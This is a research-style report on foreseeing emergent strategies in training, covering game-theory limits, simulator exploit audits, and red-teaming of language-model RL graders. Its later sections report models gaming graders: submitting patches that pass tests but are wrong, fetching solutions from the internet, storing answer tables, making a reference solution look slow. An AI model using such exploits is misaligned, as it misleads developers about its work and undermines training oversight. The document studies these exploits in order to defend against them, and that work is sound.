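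The construction first uses polynomials to approximate the equations of the system to be imitated. It then rewrites the result as a model of interacting species, adding a term that draws the total population towards 1. At this stage, the growth of a species may depend on products of several populations. An earlier method by Brenig and Goriely treats each such product as a separate species, so that only pairwise interactions remain. A standard change of variables then turns the species into actions in a game and their interactions into payoffs.

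Andrade and colleagues built a game with 11 actions that reproduces the Lorenz system, a set of equations in three variables that is a famous example of chaos. The learner's regret still goes to zero, so we can tell almost nothing about what a learner does from moment to moment by knowing that it performs well on average.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved that for some payoff tables, replicator learning can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They start from a set of polynomial equations that Cardona and others built in 2021, whose paths on a sphere in 18 dimensions carry out a computer's calculations. They extend the equations so that nearby paths move toward the sphere, shift the variables so that they are all positive, and convert the result into a game as in the 2021 proof.

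In this game, the starting mix encodes a program and its input. Play enters a certain region if and only if the program stops with a certain output. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop, so no algorithm can determine for every starting mix whether play will reach the region. Whether learning converges to an equilibrium is a question of the same kind, so it is also undecidable in general.

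The game is far from anything a designer would build. The proof guarantees that about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ actions are enough, although Andrade and colleagues think this bound is probably loose. They also note that the question may well be decidable for a specific game or learning rule. The proof needs exact continuous learning, because errors build up when learning happens in steps. They showed that multiplicative weights can simulate computations of limited length, but left open whether it can do more.

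### From the theorems to emergent strategies

None of these results helps determine whether a strategy is possible under the rules, because they start from a complete list of actions, as the analyses of poker and pricing do.

Whether a strategy does well is mostly a question for equilibrium analysis, which the theorems don't undermine. In rock-paper-scissors, chaos makes it hard to predict which mix of moves an opponent will play after a million rounds, but paper's expected score against a given mix of rock and scissors stays the same.

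The undecidability proof is the result closest to the question of whether a particular learner will find a strategy, because it concerns whether play ever reaches a region, such as one where the guard wedges the crate 90% of the time. But under the replicator dynamic, an action's share of play changes at a rate proportional to that share, so agents never add a new action or completely drop an existing one. A model that gives the crate trick a share of play from the beginning therefore leaves out the guard's real difficulty, which is that it might never stumble on the right sequence of moves.

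Designers also ask whether a step-by-step learner will reach some state within a fixed number of episodes, such as five million. This is decidable, because one can run the learner and check, but that doesn't count as foresight in the sense used here. Some games can carry out long computations, so there is probably no shortcut that works for every game. A particular game may still have an excellent one, as the constant product in rock-paper-scissors shows.

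The chaos results mainly limit forecasts of timing. In a chaotic game, a simplified model or a slightly different trial run will soon diverge from the real run, and no realistic improvement to the model will keep it accurate for long. It may therefore be impossible to predict which strategy will dominate at a particular hour of training.

A more serious argument for pessimism is that which strategies are rewarded next in an autocurriculum depends on what the opponents have already learned. If the order of events is chaotic, the conditions for a later strategy may arise in one run and not in another. Bansal and colleagues' simulated wrestlers learned different habits when trained with different random seeds, which fits this account, although nobody has shown that chaos was the cause. A designer can still prepare by forecasting what would follow in each branch, but the number of branches may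 grow quickly.

A designer can also make the system easier to predict, since she usually chooses the learning rule. Forgetting and optimistic updates both help in some games. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends the cycling results to games with hidden information, such as poker, and uses a reward that depends on the agent's own policy to bring play to an equilibrium. The reversal in coordination games suggests that a remedy proved for one type of game may make another type worse. If her environment mixes competition and teamwork, as hide-and-seek does, she cannot assume that either proof applies.

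Theory can often supply averages too, but an average can hide large swings. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties whose positions are moderate on average while they swing between extremes. Similarly, a player's strength may grow smoothly while the tactics behind it change. Averages are enough to estimate long-run payoffs, but anticipating strategy phases requires knowing about the swings. In rock-paper-scissors, players who always mix evenly have the same averages as players who spend a thousand rounds on rock, then a thousand on paper, then a thousand on scissors.

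## Checking simulators for physics and rule exploits before training

Game theory needs a complete list of possible actions, but nobody writes one out for a simulated world. The simulator's code, including its bugs, determines what is possible. Before training, a designer can find actions she overlooked by trying to exploit the simulator herself. This mostly helps with the first of the four questions, whether a strategy is possible, and it usually takes far fewer resources than a training run.

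### Why physics engines have exploits

A physics engine computes motion in short steps. In RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for robots, a step lasts 4 milliseconds, so an object moving at 10 metres per second covers 4 centimetres per step. If the engine checks for overlap only at the end of each step, the object can pass through a thin wall between checks.

Lehman and colleagues recount a related problem that Nick Cheney and his co-workers ran into when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and their bottom cells sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed these cells back out, and the repeated pushes moved the robots quickly across the floor.

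The engine created that push to correct its own error, so the push had no source in the simulated world. In box surfing, by contrast, the designers had supplied the sourceless force themselves. A little-known bug in the Torque engine let robots evolving in the video game NERO learn to wiggle straight up vertical walls.

Engines also approximate contact. MuJoCo, the engine behind hide-and-seek, lets bodies overlap slightly and separates them over several steps. PhysX, which RoboTwin uses, separates them within one step, at a speed up to a limit the user can set. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. While the robot was not touching it, the can sped up from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step and flew out of the basket.

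They traced these ejections to a distance calculation in PhysX that treats a triangle as having no area when |ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³, where ab and ac are two of its sides in metres. This affects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, which can include small pieces of a thin basket wall. The engine then typically calculated an overlap of 21.5 millimetres between a can and a wall that were not touching. Correcting that overlap in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. The flaw mostly hurt the robots. On five container tasks, 40 of the 44 failures of one control model, LingBot-VA, included an ejection. The same flaw would have helped an agent rewarded for throwing things far.

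*Midas* (2022) describes an agent that learned to put a peg in a hole in the Bullet engine, but in many of its successful attempts the peg visibly overlapped the container. When trained in a simulator that rules out overlap, the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time after about 20 rounds of training, against about 75% in Bullet. So the looser physics allowed cheating without making the task easier to learn.

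Missing limits on movement or numerical values can also create exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe early experiments with a StarCraft II combat challenge in which agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and won their battles. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a system to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The system applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format. The simulator sometimes recorded this force as zero and gave the system a perfect score for gentle braking.

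Some newer simulators are neural networks trained on recordings, and they can be wrong about events the recordings lack. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined walking policies trained in such simulators. None of the 10,000 recorded moments contained a fall. The networks predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics engine. The failed policies had reached situations 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as those reached by a policy that the simulator's original developers had trained. A designer could measure that distance while the policy is still in the simulator.

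### How to run an audit

The audit starts with an inventory of every action, every kind of object, and anything that changes the world without an agent acting, such as the StarCraft AI that took over. Zhou and colleagues found another example in the kitchen simulator RoboCasa, where a fixture sets its own door position between physics steps.

Next, the designer tests each action on each kind of object, then tests short chains of these action-object pairs. With *a* actions and *o* kinds of object, there are *a* × *o* single tests and (*a* × *o*)ᵏ chains of length *k*. For example, four actions and five kinds of object give 20 single tests and 8,000 chains of length three. If each chain takes a tenth of a second, running all 8,000 in sequence takes about 13 minutes.

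| Length of chain | Number of chains | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 400 | 40 seconds |
| 3 | 8,000 | 13 minutes |
| 4 | 160,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 6 | 64 million | 74 days |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 81 years |

Testing every pair of actions takes almost no computing time, but testing every chain of eight would take too long. Using a thousand computers would add only two or three actions to the longest chain that could be tested. If each action can have 36 directions and 10 speeds, testing even the pairs takes 60 days.

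A designer can often avoid testing long chains by starting the simulation partway through one. An exploit that takes seven links from the normal starting position may take only two if the agent starts on top of the right object. Testing every pair from 50 unusual starting arrangements takes about 33 minutes, whereas testing every chain of seven takes four years. However, some of these arrangements may be impossible for any agent to reach, so the designer still needs to check whether a flaw found this way matters.

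The tests also need rules for recognising that something has gone wrong. Programmers call a condition that should always hold an invariant. For energy, a suitable one is

E(after) − E(before) ≤ W + ε

where E is the total energy, W is the work the agents did during the step and ε allows for rounding. Others might say that no two solid bodies overlap by more than a millimetre, that every position is inside the arena, and that the learner still controls its own agent.

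Zhou and colleagues' detector shows how much care a good rule takes. It looks for an object that suddenly speeds up just after touching something, then rules out ordinary causes such as gravity. An object that drops by a height Δz reaches a speed of √(2gΔz), and the detector ignores anything slower than 1.5 times that. A can that drops 10 centimetres reaches 1.4 metres per second, so it is flagged only above 2.1. The can that left the basket at 22 metres per second would have needed a fall of about 25 metres. The detector also ignores objects carried by something else, such as bread in a basket that the robot pushes across the floor. Without these exclusions, the designer would spend her time reviewing false alarms.

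The next step is to test random and extreme inputs. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 slightly different positions, with no robot present. In PhysX with RoboTwin's settings, the can flew out in 91% of them. In MuJoCo, it flew out in 5% with the default settings, but in 42% when they made the simulator separate bodies faster. An audit therefore has to use the same settings as the planned run. Testing extreme inputs takes even less work, and a single test at the largest force the brakes could command would probably have exposed Feldt's overflow.

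A designer can look for the cause of a suspicious result by replaying it with one setting changed. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying a sample of successful behaviours with a smaller time step, tighter tolerances or altered contacts, and discarding those that no longer work. This filter is sensible, but it may also discard legitimate moves that fail when their timing shifts slightly.

Finding exploits that need long chains of actions or exact angles requires a search that learns. The designer can train a small agent for a few hours and reward it for breaking an invariant, for instance according to how much energy it creates. She can also reward it for reaching unusual states, but she has to choose which states count. Dharna and colleagues describe a Pokémon-playing agent that was rewarded for unfamiliar screens and stayed in the first town, watching the animated water and flowers.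 Baker and colleagues tried a similar reward in the hide-and-seek arena. Their agent moved boxes a lot when novelty depended only on where the boxes were, and much less when novelty also depended on rotation and speed.

One way to check a simulator is to list states that seem impossible and reward an agent for reaching them. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, Batra and colleagues did something similar by accident. Batra and colleagues used an algorithm to search for ways of walking that covered every possible proportion of time a humanoid's feet could spend on the ground, and they assumed that zero was impossible. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the floor.

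Finally, the designer repairs what she found and runs the audit again. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the faulty threshold in PhysX, the number of scripted demonstrations with an ejection fell from 18 to 1 on one task and from 6 to 0 on another. They also tried capping the speed at which PhysX separates bodies. This repair would have passed a test for ejections alone, and it made the robots better at some tasks, but LingBot-VA's success rate at placing an object in a basket fell from 87.5% to 50%.

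### What automated testers have found

Much of the evidence on how well such searches work comes from game studios, which want to find exploits before their players do. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the early systems. Wuji (2019) combined evolution with reinforcement learning. In an evaluation that included two commercial combat games, it found three new bugs, which the developers confirmed. In 2021, researchers at the game company Electronic Arts rewarded agents for novelty, and the agents covered more of a complex 3D scene than earlier exploration methods had. cMarlTest (2025) used two cooperating agents, which achieved higher coverage than a single agent on three measures.

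Coverage is a weak measure of how well a tester finds bugs, because the tester can reach the location of a flaw without doing what triggers it. *CA2* (2026) notes that earlier work has mostly maximised coverage, and instead gives its agent information about which parts of the game's code are running. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) reports better map coverage and more frequent bug discovery.

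*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026), also from Electronic Arts, is the experiment closest to a search for emergent strategies. The researchers trained a forward to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. As a baseline, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning 20 times with different random seeds. These runs found only two strategies, one type of shot from the left (nine runs) and another from the right (eleven runs).

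Their own method trains agents one after another and gives each no reward for repeating an earlier agent's strategy, which they define as the same type of shot from within two metres. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one PC and found the two baseline strategies plus eight more. They showed the results of their first experiment to the development team, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in hours of play. This is good evidence that a small search can find exploits that matter to players. It doesn't show what share of all exploits the search would find, and two runs with different seeds produced slightly different lists.

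Some agents surprised the researchers by scoring without shooting. The software failed to record these strategies because the search's designers had assumed that every goal began with a shot, the same kind of unstated assumption the search was meant to expose. The goalie also did not learn, so the experiment tested which strategies work against one fixed opponent.

Language models can test games without training. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model tester 20 tasks in two commercial online role-playing games. It completed 95% of them, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method, and found four previously unknown bugs.

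In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) measured how many bugs AI agents miss when playtesting a game. Working at Riot Games, they planted 48 bugs in an unpublished role-playing game, one in each of 48 quests or groups of quests, and kept a clean version of each. The agents had to finish the quests and report anything odd, without access to the code or the list of bugs. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the 48 bugs, or about 65%, while GPT-6 Luna found about 44%. No more than 11% of any model's reports were false alarms, but the judge was a language model from the same company as three of the four models tested.

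The testers also found between 3 and 11 bugs each that nobody had planted. This weakens the common criticism that audits detect only violations of written rules. A language model has a rough sense of how a game should work, so it can flag a floating table without a rule about tables. However, these testers were trying to complete quests as an ordinary player would, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would find exploits that require deliberately strange play. Maniar and Banatt got testers to take very different routes by giving them different personality descriptions, so a studio could presumably instruct a tester to play like a cheater.

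### What an audit misses

Suppose an audit repaired 65% of the 50 flaws in the earlier invented example, where training had a 5% chance of finding each one. About 18 flaws would remain, and the chance that training finds at least one of them would fall from 92% to about 60%. The 65% is only a rough guide because it describes quest bugs, not physics flaws. Even after an audit that finds most of the flaws, an exploit can still be more likely than not.

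An audit misses some flaws because they violate none of its invariants. Box surfing, for instance, would pass the energy rule above, since the agent's own push supplies all the energy. An audit catches box surfing only if someone has thought to add a rule for it.

Repairs can also create new exploits. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists patched their model to forbid this, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. In another case, Peter Krcah scored simulated creatures on how high their centre of gravity rose, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Evolution then produced a long pole with a heavy head,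 which toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

It is also hard to confirm that an exploit has been fixed. Fuchs and colleagues point out that if a second search doesn't find the exploit, it may just have explored other strategies. Rerunning the old agent is also inconclusive, because a slight change in the goalie may make the agent fail even though a person could still use the exploit. They conclude that testers still have to try the exploit by hand.

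An unexpected but legitimate strategy breaks no invariant. In the food-protection game, for example, the hiders walled in the seekers using only moves the designers had allowed. Searches like the one in NHL 26 can find such strategies, but a person has to look at each one and decide whether it is a problem, because the software cannot distinguish an exploit from a good shot.

### Exploits worth leaving in

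Some researchers make a reasonable case that exploits are useful. Lehman and colleagues argue that the exploits evolution finds are an efficient way to debug a simulator. Feldt's braking system, for example, led to ideas about using evolution to test software, which helped start a field of research. Safeguards can also hide informative behavior. Batra and co-workers saw their sliding humanoid only because they had removed the usual rule that ends an attempt when the body drops too low. Dharna and colleagues note that this rule makes learning easier but also suppresses solutions that work.

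The case for leaving exploits in a simulator is strongest when researchers are studying learning itself. Without box surfing, the designers of hide-and-seek might have learned less about how far competition can go. The case is weakest when a policy has to work outside the simulator it was trained in, as the walking policies that fell in every episode show.

A designer who leaves a known flaw in the simulator can use it much as Maniar and Banatt used their planted bugs. She can run a second audit with people who don't know about the flaw and see whether they find it. She can also record a forecast of whether and when the agents will find it.

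## Attacking the training environments of language models before the run

Language models learn much of their coding and computer work by reinforcement learning, and they can exploit flaws in their training environments much as other agents exploit flaws in game simulators. The flaw is usually in the grader, the program that decides whether the model has done its task. Some developers now use other language models to attack the graders before training. Several teams have published how many flaws these attacks found, and two have also reported what the model being trained did afterwards.

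### How a faulty grader trains the wrong behaviour

A typical environment gives the model a written task and a sandbox, which is an isolated computer where it can run commands. When the model finishes, a grader sets the reward. For a coding task, the grader is usually a set of tests that run the model's code and check the results. Other graders compare a file with a stored answer or use a second language model to score the work. The model gets the reward if it satisfies the grader, even if it hasn't done the task.

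*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the technology company Xiaomi on training two large models, describes a method that shows how much a single exploit can count. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and the algorithm compares the reward R of each attempt with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Suppose a task is too hard for the model, so 15 of 16 attempts fail honestly and one passes through an exploit. The average reward is 1/16, so the exploit gets A = 15/16 and each honest failure gets A = −1/16. Xiaomi's system drops any group in which all attempts pass or all fail, so it would have dropped this group if the exploit had failed too. Instead, the group stays in training, and the model learns only the exploit from it unless someone catches it.

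Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found such errors in data that had already been used to train a model. The data came from 5,016 coding sessions selected because their code passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the resulting code changes (patches) and the correct fixes on the same inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the patch and the correct fix gave different results on something the task had described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as formatting changes, but a language-model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes that had passed the tests. One of them dropped two security checks from a login service. The figure rises to 10.5% if it includes every patch that either this reviewer or a second model judged wrong. No person checked the labels.

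The harm may also spread beyond the task. Rajan cites 2025 work by Monte MacDiarmid and others in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments also misbehaved in other ways.

### Kinds of flaw, and how common they are

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted known benchmark exploits into eight classes of flaw. In some, the agent can reach the answer because the environment contains it or gives the agent more access than the task needs. In others, the agent can influence the grader. The agent and grader may share a machine, the grader may run code that the agent wrote or rely on a report that the agent could have edited, or a language-model judge may follow instructions hidden in the work it is judging. The remaining classes cover graders that check too little, for instance by looking only for a keyword.

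BenchJack directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write a working exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and scored almost perfectly on nine of them without solving any tasks. Benchmarks measure models rather than train them, but many training environments use the same kinds of tests.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, report a much lower rate. Three leading models attacked 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and broke 323 of them, or 16%. The team released these tasks with 3,632 successful attacks as a dataset called Terminal Wrench. A language model decided which passing attempts were exploits, and a manual check of 49 environments found no mistakes.

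Both audits appear to include the same 89 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Zhong and colleagues' attackers broke 13 of them, while BenchJack broke nearly all. BenchJack could read the grading code first, whereas the other attackers saw only the task description. Its exploit could still use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run, so the attackers that missed the flaw could have exploited it too. The percentage of tasks broken in an audit can therefore depend more on what the attacker knows than on the tasks.

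### Confirming exploits against the correct fix

Rajan measured the effect of the attacker's ability more directly, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, each paired with the fix the project adopted. The attacking model received the report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, which it was told not to submit. It then proposed up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem.

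A patch that passes the tests may have fixed the bug instead of exploiting the tests. To check, a second model wrote a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran this program on the correct fix and on the attacker's patch, and counted an exploit only if the results differed. Claude Sonnet 4 got patches past the tests on 14 tasks, but on three it had only reproduced the correct fix, so the check lowered its exploit rate from 28.6% to 22.4%.

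| Attacker | Tasks exploited, of 49 | Tasks where the patch also differs on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 28.3 (57.8%) | 10.7 (21.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the correct fix, average of three runs | 15.7 (32.0%) | 5 (10.2%) |

The right-hand column uses a stricter definition of "exploit", since a patch that differs only on an obscure input may be a valid alternative. The stronger model's rate is about 2.6 times the weaker one's under either definition, so the looser definition doesn't explain the gap.

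A model in training does not see the correct fix, so 32.0% is a better guide than 57.8% to what a learner as capable as Sonnet 5.5 would find. The 32.0% may be too low, because a learner gets far more than three attempts. The tasks come from only two Python projects, so the percentages may not hold for other code.

### What a clean audit is worth

Sonnet 4 found no exploit in 38 of the 49 tasks, while each run of Sonnet 5.5 exploited at least 28 tasks. Even if those included all 11 that Sonnet 4 had exploited, Sonnet 5.5 exploited at least 17 of the other 38, or 45%. A designer who knew only the overall rate would have put the chance of Sonnet 5.5 exploiting a given task at 28 in 49, or 57%. Learning that Sonnet 4 found no exploit in a task therefore lowers that chance from 57% to 45% at best.

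A single run of the stronger model also misses some exploitable tasks. Across three runs, the model exploited 35 tasks in total, at least six more than in any single run. Rajan concludes that auditors should name the attacker they used and report repeated runs.

Zhong and colleagues built a loop with three roles: a hacker attacks the grader, a fixer repairs it, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that the repaired grader still accepts real solutions. The loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. They tested it with Gemini 3 Flash as a fairly weak hacker on KernelBench, a benchmark where models write fast code for graphics processors.

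When this hacker saw only the task description and worked on a single task, it ran out of exploits after two rounds, and the loop classified the grader as robust. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, then succeeded in 61% of its attacks, the same rate as before any repairs.

Information can make up for much of the difference in ability between hackers. When the same weak hacker could read the grader's code, the final grader stopped every attack by Opus 4.7. On one task, hackers with the code twice found a way to make the reference solution look slow instead of making their own look fast, which hackers without the code never did in 49 attempts. Designers always have the grader's code, so they have little reason to withhold it from a hacker.

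Results are less complete on a more varied set of tasks. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the full loop lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate from 39% to 17%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which the hacker reads the current grader and attacks again after each accepted repair. Rajan reports that this loop cut Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. These are large improvements, but a learner that makes thousands of attempts could still find the remaining exploits.

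Attackers miss some flaws because they aren't looking for them. Rajan had an agent spend up to an hour attacking each of 61 scientific tasks, and it exploited none of them. Rajan then corrupted correct outputs for 40 tasks from the same benchmark, for instance by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Five of the 40 graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. One grader checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table. This corruption test needs no language model, and a designer could run it on any grader that scores an output file.

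An audit that searches for exploits can also miss errors that models make without trying to cheat. Rajan's attacker broke 9 of 112 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches from leading models on 103 other tasks, apparently those where the attack had found nothing. A strict review found that 12 of the patches (0.9%), spread across eight tasks, were wrong. The graders for those eight tasks were less safe than the attack had indicated, although the low rate also suggests that models seldom passed with wrong work on tasks the attack had cleared.

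### Repairs that reject honest work

Finding an exploit is often easier than fixing it. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. Typical causes were a wrong file path or a test that required the opposite of what the documentation said. A language-model judge did not reliably detect these errors. In one set of repairs, it classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

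A bad fix for an exploit can do as much harm in training as the exploit itself. If a new test rejects a correct solution while other attempts pass, the correct solution gets a negative advantage, and the model learns to avoid it.

Zhong and colleagues' repairs also blocked honest solutions. On KernelBench, they replaced the honest solver with a single reference solution to save money. That solution did not use a common method of submitting code, so testing with it did not show that the repairs had blocked that method. The final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution, and they had to relax it afterwards. On Terminal-Bench, where a model played the solver, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%.

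Tasks can remain exploitable even after careful human repair. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and exploited 23. The attacks are cheap by comparison. Rajan's attacks and checks on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36 in model fees, while Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models. An audit like this easily meets the standard of an affordable procedure, though repairing the flaws it finds may not.

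### What two training runs found after their audits

Xiaomi's developers first removed leftover solutions from their coding environments and restricted network access. They then had an agent attack the environments, guided by examples of exploits from earlier experiments. The agent found many exploits that nobody had seen during training. The developers fixed these and ran the agent again, and it repeatedly found more. They continued until the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments.

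During training, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts for both models. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so even 1% would be 250 attempts per step. The models therefore seem to have found some ways to cheat that the attacker had missed. *MiMo-V2.6* warns that this may happen as a model changes.

It is hard to say how much of the low figure is due to the screening, because there was no comparison run without it. Xiaomi had already trained the models on examples of corrected cheating, and during the run a grader set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero. Both measures would keep the rate down. The figure also leaves out any cheating the grader missed.

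In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found that 519 of the 2,698 MiMo coding tasks they used, about 19%, still had the finished solution in the sandbox. They don't say whether Xiaomi's attacker had screened these tasks. If it had, it missed a basic flaw in those 519.

Their own project trained a model in 147 environments, in teams of up to nine agents that shared a reward. They audited the environments before launch. During the run, they kept checking what the agents did and merged 305 more fixes across 114 of the environments' code repositories. Many of these fixes were unrelated to cheating.

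| Type | Problem | Repositories with a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Feedback revealed part of the answer | 60 |
| Exploit | A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Exploit | Agents passed the work to an existing tool instead of building their own | 15 |
| Exploit | Agents could recover the solution from the sandbox or the internet | 14 |
| Exploit | The reward favoured something other than doing the task well | 11 |
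| Exploit | Agents stored a table of known answers | 2 |
| Breakage | Technical failures ended sessions | 49 |
| Breakage | The grader scored repeat submissions again | 48 |
| Breakage | Grading was wrong or tasks were impossible | 34 |
| Breakage | Input that should not have counted ended the task | 24 |
| Breakage | Agents interfered with each other's files or grading | 24 |
| Breakage | Checks blocked honest work or hid results | 23 |
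| Breakage | Language-model graders failed | 11 |
| Breakage | Task lists were faulty | 3 |

A repository can appear in several rows, so the rows do not add up to 114. At least 60 repositories, slightly more than half, needed a fix for some kind of exploit, but Zarov and colleagues do not divide the 305 fixes between exploits and breakage. A fix does not show that agents had used the flaw, and nobody can calculate a miss rate from the 305 fixes without knowing how many flaws the earlier audits caught.

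Designers could have foreseen some of these exploits, in the sense used here, by submitting a program that always gives the same answer and checking its score. This test takes minutes and requires no knowledge of the exploit. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the score that a constant answer earns. The team now checks that constant answers score close to zero.

Other exploits were harder to foresee in detail, even when designers expected the right kind. One environment asked agents to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Its designers expected agents to store answers to the public test programs, so they had the grader also test copies with different names and spacing. One agent got around this by storing its answers in a form that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, against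 289 for the best honest attempt.

After the team removed leaked solutions from one environment, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched the solution from the internet instead. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes how another laboratory similarly combined clean-up before training, blocking during attempts and later review, but it reports no rates that would show how well this worked.

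### From fixed graders to changing opponents

Most of this evidence comes from a single agent facing a fixed grader. The agent can be rewarded for exploiting a flaw in the grader from its first attempt, because the exploit doesn't depend on an opponent acting first. The code that keeps score in a competitive game can have the same flaws, and a designer can attack it in the same way before training, so the evidence about grader flaws should apply fairly directly to autocurricula.

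Strategies that depend on an opponent are harder to find in an audit. In the courier game, an attacker would have no reason to report the crate trick unless it faced a courier that could already walk to either doorway. An audit of an autocurriculum therefore has to specify the opponents as well as the attacker, and the opponents that matter may not exist until training produces them.

Rajan's method of confirming exploits also needs a correct solution for comparison. Hide-and-seek has no correct way to play, so a person would still have to judge each winning strategy.

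The cycle of attack and repair resembles a small autocurriculum, since each repair changes the attacker's task. Testing a repair against old strategies can reveal little about how well it resists new ones. Wang and colleagues had an agent patch the benchmarks once, and almost none of the original exploits worked afterwards. But when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Three rounds of repair brought that share below 10% on four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on two of them. Repeated patching worked well where the original design kept the agent away from the grader, but designs that put the two together needed rebuilding.

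Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker from the same generation of models as the learner is unlikely to miss what the learner would find, because the two are capable of similar tricks. This is plausible at the start of a run but becomes less so as the learner improves, and in an autocurriculum the opponents improve too. A designer could repeat the audit with a recent copy of the learner as the attacker, but only after the run had started.

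Avalon-M1's teams come closest to testing the effect of other agents. In 24 repositories, agents interfered with one another through shared files, counters or graders, a fault that an attacker working alone could easily miss. But these agents were teammates who shared a reward, so the run is little evidence of how rivals would behave in the same environments.

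## Training opponents to search for missed strategies

Some strategies, like the crate trick, are useful only against a competent opponent. To find them, researchers freeze a trained agent so that it stops learning, then train a new agent solely to beat it. If the new agent wins with play that the frozen agent cannot handle, it has probably found a strategy that ordinary self-play missed. Researchers call the new agent an adversarial policy, or adversary, and the frozen agent its victim.

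Freezing the victim makes learning easier, because a frozen victim is as much a fixed part of the environment as the walls are. The adversary's results also put a lower limit on how badly the victim can lose:

exploitability = max u(opponent) − v ≥ u(adversary) − v

Here u is an opponent's average payoff against the victim, the maximum is over all possible opponents, and v is the payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. If a win counts 1, a loss counts 0 and the game favours neither side, v is 0.5. An adversary that wins 97% of its games then shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.47. Repeated losses by an adversary are only weak evidence that the victim is hard to exploit, because a stronger adversary may exist.

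### Opponents that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against the simulated wrestlers, runners and penalty kickers that Bansal and colleagues had created. Those agents had trained through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and received a reward only at the end of each episode. Its training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

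In the contest where a runner has to get past a blocker, the blocker trained through self-play won 47% of episodes, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then beat the adversary in 99% of episodes. The same change raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. The adversary was therefore winning because of how the runner reacted to seeing it, rather than by physically blocking the runner.

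Blockers that did nothing or moved at random won less than 1% of episodes, so a designer who tested only those would have wrongly concluded that the runner could handle strange opponents.

The adversarial goalkeeper also never stood up, and it beat the median kicker more often than any goalkeeper trained through self-play did. This result is less striking because goalkeepers that did nothing or moved at random already won 30% to 50% of the time.

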